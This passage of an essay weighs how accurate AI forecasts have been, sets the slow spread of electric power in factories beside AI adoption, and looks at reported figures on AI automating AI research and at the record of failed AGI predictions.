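The two rows on revenue and AI-assisted work contradict the idea that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its economic effects. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey were nearly right about tests but underestimated revenue by almost half. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, was too optimistic about tests and far too pessimistic about revenue, which they called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom". The Census Bureau and McKinsey figures show that AI has had little effect on most firms so far, but that is evidence of overestimation only if someone predicted a larger effect.

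The accuracy of AI forecasts seems to depend more on who made them than on whether they concerned AI's abilities or the economy. Expert panels' forecasts have mostly been too low or about right on both subjects, while company leaders' have more often been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and selects the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often leaders are right. Todd is more generous to company leaders, and says that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

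### Why electricity took forty years

Economists have an older explanation for why an impressive technology can have little effect on productivity. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once looked equally disappointing.

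Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only about 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply only then. David attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

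The delay came from the way factories were built. A steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. The first owners to buy electric motors often used one to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few wanted to demolish a working steam-powered factory, so the change had to wait until old buildings wore out and engineers had learned to design new ones.

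Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws change, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They cite evidence that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

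Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust tests as a guide to usefulness. Passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because that job does not consist of answering exam questions. Epoch AI makes a similar point about tests of AI research, whose tasks are far neater than work on a program with millions of lines of code.

The history of electricity explains why a useful technology may have little effect on productivity after several years, but it does not show that AI is in that position. A technology that will never be worth much also has little effect at first, and an investor in 1899 could not have used productivity figures to tell the two apart. The comparison with electricity will look much stronger if companies that have reorganised their work around AI pull well ahead of similar companies that only gave their staff a chatbot.

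### Could AI shorten its own delay?

The most serious objection to predicting AI's future from electricity's past is that AI may be able to improve itself and help put itself to use, whereas a dynamo could not design a better dynamo or plan a new factory around it. If AI systems did most AI research, better models could arrive faster. They might also do much of the work of adapting a company's software and procedures, which could speed up adoption.

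The companies say the first part has begun. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026. It also said Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

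In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic reported a little over 80 per cent. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes, because even a programmer who writes no code still has to decide what the AI should write and check the result.

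Estimates of how much AI has sped up work vary widely. In an early-2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later, but the surveys used different samples and kinds of average.

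These differences matter because Kokotajlo's forecast of the automated coder starts with the extra speed AI provides, which is the speed-up minus 1, and assumes that it keeps doubling. If programmers now work twice as fast, the extra is 1. He estimates that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20, or an extra of 19. Getting there takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months at five months each. With METR's range as the starting point, the same formula gives 33 to 44 months. The forecast also assumes that only technical difficulty slows the work, which the training pauses of 2026 make doubtful.

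Faster programming also does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes wide disagreement over whether automating AI research would transform the economy or have a much smaller effect.

Whether AI progress accelerates without limit depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 1 per cent gain in AI leads to a further gain of 0.5 per cent, which leads to another of 0.25 per cent, and so on, the gains add up to 2 per cent and the process dies out. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process keeps going. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback in AI research is not yet self-sustaining. AI could therefore already be speeding up research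 without having started a runaway process, though one could still start if each gain begins to contribute more to the next.

Faster research would not remove all the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because hospitals and other institutions would still have to change their rules. The objection to their argument is strongest for new companies, which can organise around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with electric motors.

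### Have AI researchers cried wolf?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since at least 1958, when Simon and Newell published their ten-year forecasts. The failure of earlier predictions is a good reason to trust new ones less, but it doesn't show that human-level AI isn't coming. Some people nevertheless conclude that the latest predictions deserve no more attention than the earlier ones.

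Failed predictions are evidence about the people who make them. If researchers would predict AGI within twenty years whether or not it was close, their prediction is no evidence that it is close. The cluster of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found suggests that many researchers did roughly that. This is a reason to ignore such predictions and look at other evidence, but not a reason to expect that AGI is far off.

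The long wait for AGI is weak evidence against its arriving soon. Suppose AGI has the same unknown chance of arriving every year, and that in 1958 every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely. After n years without AGI, the probability that it arrives in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). After 68 years, the probability for the next ten is 10/79, or about 13 per cent. The starting assumption is too generous, since it gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year. In 2021 Tom Davidson made a more careful calculation of this kind for Open Philanthropy and got about 8 per cent by 2036.

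Neither figure takes into account anything researchers have learned about AI since 1958. A forecaster should raise them if today's systems can do much of what AGI requires, and lower them if important abilities are missing. The failure of perceptrons and hand-written rules is poor evidence about systems that prove theorems and write software. But even Hassabis names learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and there may be others.

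Current forecasters also differ from the boy who cried wolf because many of their intermediate predictions have come roughly true. If events always take 50 per cent longer than a forecaster predicts, listeners can correct for the delay and still learn from the forecasts. That correction may not work for AGI, though. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting the next year's test scores than those who expected it later, so a good short-term record does not show whose AGI date to believe.

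Sceptics have also made wrong predictions about what AI would not do. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) listed ten things its author did not expect AI to manage by the end of the year, including playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June one of Anthropic's models finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and by August the author thought that prediction had probably failed.

Several well-known predictions set 2027 as the date for AGI. They include the State of AI Report's and the one in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight major predictions to be on track and one, that freely available models would fade, to be clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood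 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* made that prediction more precise and gave it a chance of about 6 per cent. If these dates pass without AGI, the people who set them will deserve less trust. But most other forecasters already expect 2027 to be too early, so a miss would give them very little reason to change their forecasts for 2030 or 2040.
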